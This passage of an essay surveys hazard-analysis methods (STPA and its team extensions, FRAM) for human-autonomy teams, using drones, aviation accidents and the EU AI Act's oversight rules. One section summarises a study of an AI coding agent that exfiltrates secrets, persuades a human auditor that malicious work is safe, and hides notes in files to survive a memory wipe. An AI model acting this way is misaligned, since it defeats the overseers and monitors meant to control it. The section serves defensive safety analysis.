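In step 1, the analyst lists losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For example, a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind. Engineers cannot control the wind, so they focus on preventing the release. For the drones, the hazards included flying too close together and not completing the mission.

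In step 2, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up it, so the operator is above the fleet controller, which is above the drones. A downward arrow means that one party can send the other a command, but the other may not obey it.

In STPA, a "controller" is any person or machine that gives commands. Each controller has a process model, its set of beliefs about the thing it controls and the surroundings. A person's process model is the mental model described earlier, while a machine's may be a few stored values. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. A controller with a false process model can give a dangerous command even when its reasoning is sound.

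Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident in Moscow in which an aircraft's control system and its pilots both acted on false information within seconds of each other. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The control system therefore treated the aircraft as still flying and kept the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. Keeping the reversers shut would have been correct in flight, and increasing power would have been correct if the reversers had been open.

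In step 3, the analyst takes each command and looks for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which Johnson and colleagues applied to the operator's approval of a plan:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller withholds it | The operator does not approve a plan that meets the mission's goals |
| The controller gives it | The operator approves a plan that does not meet them |
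| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves a good plan so late that it no longer meets them |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because approval takes only an instant |

In step 4, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about and how a safe command could fail to take effect. Johnson and colleagues give several for the late approval. The plan may have become urgent only after the operator received it, without any alert. The fleet controller may revise the plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next arrives, as with the landing order that keeps changing. Or the operator may approve the plan in time, but interference delays the command on its way to the drones.

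The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers, all from a simple diagram of a system that nobody had designed in detail. One recommendation was to alert the operator when a task becomes urgent, and one question was who should check that a plan is still suitable if time passes between its approval and execution.

Deciding which of the 65 recommendations to follow first is harder. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to. This doesn't help in the drone example, because each of the three unsafe approvals in the table can lead to every hazard and every loss on the list. STPA doesn't supply probabilities either. Leveson and Thomas argue that people and software do not fail at random as a worn part does. That is a good reason to distrust a precise failure rate for an operator, but a team that can make only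 ten changes still needs some idea of which problems will be common.

### A person and a drone that can both order a landing

In step 3, the analyst writes each unsafe command as a sentence about one controller, such as "the operator approves the plan too late". The sentence can include another party's behaviour as part of the situation. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the control structure may reveal two controllers who can send conflicting commands to the same component. An analyst can therefore find such conflicts with ordinary STPA, but gets little prompting to look for them. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) concluded that the method needed more guidance on teams.

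The handbook's advice to keep diagrams simple can make conflicts harder to see. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with two or three pilots grouped as one "flight crew". If an analyst had drawn the Tupolev crew at Überlingen this way, the diagram would have hidden the disagreement between the copilot and the instructor over TCAS. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to add detail later, so the risk is that an analyst stops before separating the pilots.

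An example with invented numbers shows what an analyst can miss by looking at one controller at a time. A search drone is hovering 60 metres up with 90 seconds of battery left. A rescue worker wants it to land in a car park 300 metres to the east, while the drone's software would choose a meadow 300 metres to the west. Either trip takes 30 seconds of flight and 20 seconds of descent, and the software takes another 8 seconds to choose a site. The motors follow the most recent order.

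| Rescue worker | Drone's software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a landing | Gives no order | The drone lands in the car park with 40 seconds of battery left |
| Gives no order | Orders a landing | The drone lands in the meadow with 32 seconds left |
| Orders a landing in the car park, and repeats the order when the drone turns away | Orders a landing in the meadow, and does the same | Overlap: the drone flies back and forth until its battery runs out |
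| Gives no order, expecting the drone to land by itself | Gives no order, because it leaves landings to the worker while the radio works | Gap: the drone hovers until its battery runs out |
| Looks for a clear spot, then hands the decision over with 55 seconds left | Takes 8 seconds to choose the meadow | Late transfer: the battery runs out 3 seconds before touchdown, with the drone 9 metres up |
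| Keeps the decision, having seen walkers in the meadow | Orders a landing in the meadow anyway | Mismatch: the drone comes down among the walkers |

Analysing the worker and the software separately leads to bad requirements here. An analyst looking only at the worker would mark "gives no order when the battery is low" as unsafe and require the worker to order a landing. The same reasoning would require the software to order one too. If the designers adopt both requirements, they remove the gap but create the overlap.

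A better rule would pass the decision to the software permanently if the worker has not ordered a landing by the time 70 seconds of battery remain. Exactly one party would then be in charge of the decision at any time, and the software would have 12 seconds more than it needs. But the rule would not protect the walkers, because after the handover the worker could see them but could no longer keep the drone away. The designers could add a command that marks a place as off limits, and the analyst would then have to examine that command too.

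The rule also depends on the worker and the drone using the same figure for remaining battery time. If the worker's display is 15 seconds out of date, it shows 80 seconds when only 65 remain. The worker thinks there is time to choose a site and orders a landing in the car park, but the drone ignores the order.

### Searching every combination

Andrew Kopeikin developed a systematic version of this search, called STPA-Teaming, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), which Leveson supervised. The analyst checks the combinations of commands for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority, the four labels in the landing table.

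Two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Kopeikin and colleagues add eight more for timing, which cover whether one controller starts or stops a command before the other starts or stops theirs. For each combination, the analyst then looks for a situation in which it would lead to a hazard.

The timing rows matter most in a handover. If the worker gives up control before the software takes it, nobody is in control for a moment, and if the software takes control first, both are in control at once. Neither order is always safer, because a brief gap may be harmless when a drone is hovering but may cause a crash when it is about to land.

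The number of combinations grows very quickly. Three controllers with four commands each have 2¹² = 4,096 ways to give or withhold them, even before the analyst considers timing or the situation. Kopeikin limits this growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction, leaving out detail until it is needed, and automates part of the search.

Abstraction can reduce the number of combinations to examine. In a simplified example, the analyst records only whether nobody, one party or several parties give each of the four commands, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations instead of 4,096. The analyst needs to identify the parties only when a combination looks dangerous. Suppose the dangerous combination is that several parties order a landing and nobody gives any other command. There are then just four cases to check, the three possible pairs and all three parties together.

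Shortening the list can hide unsafe combinations. "One party orders a landing" may look safe in the short list, but if only the rescue worker can see the walkers, the safety of the landing depends heavily on which party orders it. An analyst has to keep any difference between the parties that could change the outcome, and may not know in advance which differences those are.

### Why a combination might occur

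Once the analyst has found an unsafe combination, the next task is to explain it. Some causes lie within one controller, such as a software error or an overworked operator. Others lie in how the controllers work together, and for these Kopeikin and colleagues list nine "collaborative dynamics":

| Dynamic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The controllers' process models agree where they need to | The worker and the drone have the same figure for the battery |
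| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate without one commanding the other | Two aircraft's TCAS units settle which one will climb |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies what another needs to finish its task | A remote agent answers a driverless taxi's question |
| Shared authority | More than one controller can command the same thing | The worker and the drone can each order a landing |
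| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another | A lane-keeping system returns the steering to the driver |
| Dynamic authority | The commands that a controller may give change with the situation | The drone may pick its own landing site only if it loses radio contact |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The controllers change who supervises whom | A drone takes the lead when the lead aircraft turns back |
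| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the team | A second drone joins the search |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links within the system appear or disappear | The drone flies behind a ridge and loses contact |

The analyst can use the list to question each unsafe combination. If the worker and the drone both withhold the landing order, asking about cognitive alignment might reveal that each expects the other to act. Asking about dynamic connectivity might reveal that the drone waits for an order even after its radio has failed. An analyst using Larwood and colleagues' OODA² diagrams would have to find these causes without such a list.

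Kopeikin and colleagues also describe the structure of a team along seven dimensions. The right-hand column here applies them to the air traffic controller and the TCAS units at Überlingen, who were both directing the Tupolev:

| Dimension | Possible values | Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Two humans, a human and a machine, or two machines | A human and machines |
| Hierarchy | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture | Peers, since neither could command the other |
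| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Disconnected |
| Information exchange | Active messages, passive observation, or none, so that each has to predict the other | None, unless a crew reported a TCAS order by radio |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Prescribed, but by incomplete rules |
| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in use | Designed separately |
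| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed | Cooperative |

The table makes the missing link between the controller and TCAS easy to spot. Hindsight helps, but an analyst could have written everything in the right-hand column in 2001, because none of it depends on the accident.

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature in this way, from drone light shows to aircraft flying in formation. In their sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use, though they caution that the sample does not represent all systems. If the pattern holds more widely, designers are planning teams that have no accident records to learn from, which makes an analysis of the design more valuable but harder to check.

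Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of a system will probably find something the first missed, even with the same method. Kopeikin also invented the method he was testing. To separate the effect of the method from that of the extra effort, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of hours, and have only one group use STPA-Teaming.

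Someone else has also used the method. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), another MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, applies it to aircraft that exchange data by laser. The link works only if the aircraft have a clear line of sight and point their lasers precisely, so they have to coordinate while moving. Bishop found ways that poor coordination, as well as failed components, could break the link. The system was an early concept, so she had no flight records to compare with her results.

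### STPA-Coordination and a Norwegian drone course

Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) had already extended STPA to teams in a different way. In his method, STPA-Coordination, the analyst works from four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that good coordination depends on, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These elements point the analyst more directly to what a team may lack than STPA-Teaming does, where the analyst first lists what the controllers might do together and then looks for causes. Johnson also wrote a companion version for analysing accidents and applied it to a Patriot friendly-fire case from 2003.

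In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress that coordination differs from communication. The Tupolev crew and the Zurich controller, for example, talked by radio but failed to coordinate. Pennington and colleagues modelled a pilot's drone wingman in standard engineering software. This took 54 hours, and they found that the later steps needed more creativity and knowledge of the system. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents the method for human-autonomy teams in general.

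The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied STPA-Coordination to people learning to fly real drones. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied a five-day certification course with a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and watched the results, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The drones could avoid collisions, land and carry out surveillance by themselves.

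Stensrud and colleagues concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one of them, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. The researchers had voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings from the course. They report three main problems:

- Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message from a colleague was an order or a suggestion, especially when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks.
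- Alerts such as "new detection" were useful, but with several drones in the air there were sometimes too many of them. Trainees missed cues or responded late.
- Trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would give priority to, and whether it would continue with a task. The drones' automatic responses to a lost radio link or a low battery nevertheless worked reliably.

According to Stensrud and colleagues, the operators in both sessions had followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines, so the problems are the kind STPA is designed to find. The confusion over orders arose between two people, so an analyst who drew them as a single "operator" would have had no arrow on which to record it.

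Recommendations about alerts can work against each other. After analysing the supervised drones, Johnson and colleagues recommended an alert for tasks that become urgent. Trainees in Norway already had more alerts than they could handle, so Stensrud and colleagues recommend filtering alerts and ranking them by importance. They also want the display to show the status of each task and who has authority to give which commands.

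Instructors and observers had noticed coordination problems on the course before the analysis began, and those observations prompted it. The analysis organised these known problems, which is useful because "the operators seemed confused" is much harder to fix than "the vehicle operator cannot tell an order from a suggestion". But it is not evidence that the method would have found the problems in advance. Stensrud and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that the resulting changes "directly improved" operators' grasp of who had authority, because they report no before-and-after measurements. They could get better evidence by listing the problems they expect on the next course and having observers who have not seen the list record what happens.

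### Interdependence analysis and FRAM

STPA focuses on what could go wrong with a command. Interdependence analysis, part of the coactive design approach that Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues set out in 2014, starts instead by breaking a job into tasks. Designers list the abilities each task requires. For each ability, they record how well each party could manage alone and how much the others could help.

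In the landing example, the drone can fly to a site on its own, but it may not reliably see people on the ground. The worker can see them, and could help if the design allows it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues then ask what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. The worker needs to see the drone's chosen site, know when it will start to descend and be able to forbid the landing. An analyst using this method would probably have thought of the "off limits" command from the start, whereas one using the STPA-style table found it only as a repair. But interdependence analysis doesn't include a search through combinations of commands, so the designer could still overlook the case in which both parties order a landing.

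In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, the analyst describes the work as a set of functions, such as "choose a landing site". Each function has an input, an output, preconditions, resources, time limits and controls. The analyst then looks for how small, everyday variations in several functions could add up.

The 70-second rule has a weakness of this sort. Suppose the handover happens 3 seconds late, the software takes 12 seconds to choose a site instead of 8, and a headwind adds 6 seconds to the flight. The total delay is 3 + 4 + 6 = 13 seconds, one more than the margin, so the battery runs out just before the drone touches down. Any one of these delays alone could occur every week without causing trouble. An analyst using STPA might also find this case by asking why a landing order could come too late, but the method encourages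 a search for a single bad command, which this case doesn't have. FRAM directs attention to the combination of delays, although the analyst still has to measure them to know whether their total exceeds the margin.

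## Whether analysis before deployment finds the failures that occur

Few studies have directly tested which of STPA, FRAM and OODA² diagrams finds the failures that later happen. Most available studies compare how many hazards the methods list, and some discuss whether different analysts using the same method would produce the same list. A method could list the most hazards and give consistent results across analysts but still miss the failure that causes the accident.

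### Longer lists

The usual alternatives to STPA are two older methods, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and works out the effects. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Participants' average effectiveness score was 12% higher with STPA than with FMEA and 21% higher than with fault trees. They also took 22 minutes longer with STPA than with FMEA and 28 minutes longer than with fault trees, so some of STPA's advantage may come from the extra time.

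STPA's lead over FMEA is also less certain than it looks. If the two methods were equally effective, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021), but the researchers made at least 15 such comparisons. After a strict correction for 15 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.003, STPA's lead over fault trees is still significant (p = 0.001) but its lead over FMEA is not.

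Teikari (2014) reviewed STPA and three older methods (FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP) for the control systems of nuclear plants, and reported that STPA had found faults in some systems that the older methods missed. A fair comparison would also count the faults that the older methods found and STPA missed.

Even an accurate count of unsafe commands can mislead, because it depends on how much the analyst puts in the diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that an extended version, DeepSTPA, found. DeepSTPA also covers commands that people give while developing the system, and it describes the machine-learning parts in more detail. The paper acknowledges that putting more commands in the diagram produces a longer list of unsafe ones. DeepSTPA is also slower and more complex.

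An automated analysis can list as many unsafe commands as the diagram allows. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a language model carried out an STPA in which a program created one slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The model filled all 156 slots and marked none "not applicable". Human analysts do leave some slots blank, as Johnson and colleagues did because an operator's approval of a drone plan cannot last too long. All 156 entries may describe real dangers, but a model that filled every slot regardless of danger would produce the same total.

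A longer list of hazards can lead a team to fix fewer of the ones that would cause accidents. Suppose one method lists 40 hazards, 6 of which would cause accidents, and another lists 120, 7 of which would. If the team has time to fix ten and picks them at random, it will fix an average of 1.5 accident-causing hazards from the short list and about 0.6 from the long one. The long list is better only if the team can tell which hazards are likely to cause accidents.

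FMEA gives some help in ranking failures. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares it with STPA on a forward collision avoidance system for cars. In a common form of FMEA, the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a number from 1 to 125. STPA has no such number. But multiplying can put failures in the wrong order. A fatal failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 5 × 1 × 2 = 10, while a minor failure that is more likely and harder to detect scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

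### An AI safety case as the comparison

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent can be trusted. A weaker model checks its work, a human auditor inspects anything suspicious, and a security team can shut the whole deployment down. Mylius started from 18 hazards and followed one of them, in which the agent sends the company's secrets outside. He then traced four unsafe commands back to possible causes:

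- The security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because managers want the research finished.
- The agent persuades the auditor that a malicious solution is safe.
- A command to wipe the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks whether it worked.
- The agent hides notes to itself in ordinary files, where they survive the wipe.

Mylius compared these results with Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for the same scenario, and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. However, he notes that Korbak and colleagues did not intend it to be exhaustive, and he did not try another method for comparison. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might reach similar results. FMEA, or an afternoon of discussion among the same experts, might have found the same four causes.

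The exercise shows that STPA can identify specific and plausible problems in a team of people and AI agents, including organisational ones such as pressure from managers. Mylius proposes a pilot study to test whether it works better than the techniques companies already use. One or two people would analyse a real threat, compare their results with those of the company's current techniques, and record the cost.

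### Whether two analysts get the same list

A safety assessment should not depend heavily on which analyst does it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes how to test this for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) by having several analysts apply it independently to the same system, then comparing the unsafe commands and loss scenarios they identify. The paper leaves such a study to others, but warns that analysts with different perspectives will draw different diagrams of the control structure, which every later step of STPA builds on. It recommends fixed steps for drawing the diagram and a minimum set of unsafe commands and causes to consider.

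There is little evidence on how closely human analysts agree. Language models are a rough substitute, because several of them can be given the same analysis to do. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, models from five companies applied standard STPA to three hardware systems, and their thoroughness varied by a factor of more than three. The variation among human analysts could be smaller or larger.

It can also be hard to decide whether two lists agree. In the same work, a second language model made 270 judgements about the results, and its agreement with the original scoring had a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both judges accept half the items, a kappa of 0.39 means they agree on about 70% of them, compared with 50% by chance. The two scorings also produced different totals.

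Comparing two analysts' lists of unsafe commands would give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose one analyst finds 40 and the other finds 50, with 30 on both lists, so they have found 60 different commands between them. The second analyst found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If that analyst also found 75% of all the unsafe commands in the system, the total is 50/0.75 ≈ 67, and about 7 are on neither list. The estimate assumes that what one analyst misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Two people who learned from the same handbook will probably overlook some of the same commands, so the true total is likely to be higher.

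Standards can reduce the variation. SAE J3307, published in 2025, sets out the steps and expected products of an STPA. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit that used this standard to check a government-funded project lasting several years. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing the results its sponsors expected, and they had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. An auditor can use a standard to check that a team carried out every step, but two teams could follow every step and still draw different diagrams.

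### Comparing the list with later failures

The most useful test would be a blind one, in which analysts list the failures they expect from a system already in service, using its design documents but not its accident records. Other people would then compare the list with what had gone wrong and count the failures it predicted, the failures it missed, and the listed failures that never happened.

No blind test of this kind appears to exist for human-autonomy teams. Kopeikin found new causes of unsafe control by comparing two analyses, the Norwegian researchers organised problems that instructors had already noticed, and Larwood and colleagues have not tried their OODA² procedure on a real system. Eurocontrol warned about the reversal logic in TCAS before the Überlingen collision, but one correct warning is not enough to estimate how often such analysis succeeds.

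Google tried using STPA to analyze the reliability of its online services. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But the incidents had already happened, so the engineers may have known where to look, and the systems were not human-autonomy teams. John Thomas, one of the two people who reported the result, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

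Thomas has also been involved in the official evaluations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) with a note that the report is not FAA policy. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes a review team with experts from the FAA, NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the European and Brazilian regulators. Their participation makes the evaluation more independent, but expert review is still a weaker test than a sealed list of predictions.

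Even a blind test would be hard to interpret. If engineers act on a good analysis, the failures it predicted do not happen, and the record looks the same as after a false alarm. To avoid this, researchers would need systems whose designers had never seen the predictions. Famous accidents also make poor test cases because most safety analysts know about them, and the accident reports are probably in language models' training data.

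### The Boeing 737 MAX

An analysis can consider the failure that later occurs and still be flawed, as Boeing's was for the 737 MAX. The aircraft was a new version of an older airliner, with larger engines. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

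According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and one of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high reading. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they stopped using the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

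Boeing's safety assessment considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, including the largest movement the software could command. Boeing rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training.

Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

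Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the tests did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor. On the real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The simulator tests and the safety report that the NTSB reviewed left out all of these warnings.

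Three crews met the full set of warnings:

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° higher | Countered several nose-down movements, then used the cutout switches, turned the trim back on and cut it off again | Landed safely, trimming by hand |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board |
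| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° higher | Countered two movements, used the cutout switches, and later apparently turned the trim back on | Crashed near Ejere, killing all 157 people on board |

On Lion Air 610, MCAS pushed the nose down about every 18 seconds, and the crew kept trimming it back up. All but the last few corrections worked, so the fault did not look like the continuous runaway Boeing had assumed. The movements also stopped when the crew lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, and resumed only after the crew raised the flaps again. This was an authority mismatch, because the crew and MCAS kept reversing each other's inputs. It was also an understanding mismatch, because MCAS acted on a false reading, and the crew had no display that connected the stick shaker, the disagreeing instruments and the moving stabiliser.

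Pilots had better instructions by the time of the Ethiopian flight. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and evidently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder captured two short electric trim movements about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the trim was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

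Boeing had already listed this hazard, so a longer list would not have helped. It misjudged how pilots would respond, and its test could not expose the mistake because the simulator left out the alerts that made the situation confusing. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight landed safely, which shows that the expected response was possible. But even they countered several trim movements first, and they switched the trim off and back on before leaving it off.

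An STPA analyst would have had to explain why a crew might not use the cutout switches, and might have thought of the competing alerts, though that is easy to claim in hindsight. The analyst could also have stopped at "the crew does not notice the movement", which would have been incomplete because a crew that noticed every movement could still fail to see which procedure applied. Putting unwarned crews in a simulator with a failed sensor would have been a more direct check.

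The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports, and NTSB officials stressed in announcing them that they had not analysed the pilots' actions. They made seven recommendations to the FAA, which come to four demands:

- Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking account of every alert that could appear, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. Makers of other large airliners should do the same.
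- The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- It should develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then write them into its rules and guidance.
- It should set standards for systems that show crews which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems.

### What the certification rules said about pilots

The rules in force in 2019 already covered much of this. They required alerts that crews could understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appeared at once. Controls and warnings had to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. A manufacturer's analysis had to cover the warning cues, the required crew action and the ability to detect faults. Pilots had to be able to initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength.

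The gap was in the guidance on how to show compliance. Manufacturers could assume that pilots would respond correctly, and the guidance did not make clear how several simultaneous alerts should affect that assumption. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and industry had said that no method was available for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but was concerned that the FAA still did not require them.

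*A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents AIR6913, a document on using STPA for civil aircraft. AIR6913 is intended only for companies that already follow the usual safety assessment or development processes, and it describes STPA as a supplement to them. This seems sensible, because the case for replacing FMEA and fault trees with STPA rests largely on comparisons of how many problems each method lists.

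### Systems that change after the analysis

A further objection is that a learning system may change after the analysis. Retraining can alter what the machine does without changing any of the boxes or arrows in a diagram. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, an update made the AI more accurate but made the team perform worse, even though the worker and the AI exchanged the same kinds of information as before.

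A defender of STPA can reply that the analyst does not need to know why a machine gives an unsafe command. A command to land a drone among walkers is dangerous whether the cause is a bug, a bad camera or recent retraining, and a rule that keeps the drone away from people helps in every case. Analysts can also include the process of change in the diagram. DeepSTPA includes commands from the development stage, and the paper on self-adaptive systems separates the part of a system that does the work from the part that adjusts it. An engineer can then ask what happens if an adjustment comes at the wrong time.

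Mylius adds that a control structure makes an analysis easier to update. Engineers can trace each hazard to particular commands, so when something changes they can see which parts to revise. This works well for a new sensor or approval step, but less well for retraining, which may change every output of the model slightly and leave engineers unable to tell which parts of the analysis are affected.

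A diagram also helps little when a machine uses something in a way its designers did not anticipate. In Mylius's example, the agent needed access to files for its work and used them as a secret memory. His list includes this use because he thought of it, and nobody knows how many others he missed.

Simulation can reveal behaviour that no analyst listed, because engineers watch what the machine does. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, and Boeing's simulator did not include the alerts. Monitoring a system in service avoids that problem, but the evidence takes time to build up. If a failure has not occurred in n independent opportunities, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. If a fleet of driverless cars meets 600 stopped school buses between two software updates and passes none of them illegally, the true rate could still be as high as 3/600,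 or 1 in 200. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 buses without a failure, and engineers may have to start counting again after the next update.

The objection holds for an analysis that engineers do once and never revise. Revising the analysis and monitoring the system are enough when failures are common enough to show up between system updates, or mild enough that people can learn from them without serious harm. For rare and deadly failures in a system that changes every few weeks, monitoring is too slow, and engineers have to limit what the machine can do or test each update much more heavily before release.

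### The European Union's human-oversight duties

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
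- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties, including providing competent oversight, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

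These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
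| AI in machinery | Not directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in civil aviation | Not directly. The Commission must take the requirements into account when it makes aviation rules |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and companies can keep selling new units of the same model. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A developer might argue that retraining a model on new data doesn't change its design, which would keep the system exempt even though it behaves differently.

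Article 14 names the right abilities, but people who have a control may still be unable to use it in time. The 737 MAX crews could override MCAS at any moment and had switches to disconnect it, but they lacked a clear picture of what was wrong. The duties on understanding and interpretation address that problem. The Ethiopian flight also shows why the words "safe state" matter. The cutout switches stopped the trim motor but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

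The duty on automation bias is weaker. Article 14 does not prescribe a test of whether overseers notice a wrong output and correct it in time, and a provider could try to meet the duty with a warning in the manual. On Volvo's test track, explicit instructions did not stop drivers from hitting an object they were looking at. To find out whether overseers catch errors in time, a regulator would have to ask for trials with realistic failures that the overseers do not expect.
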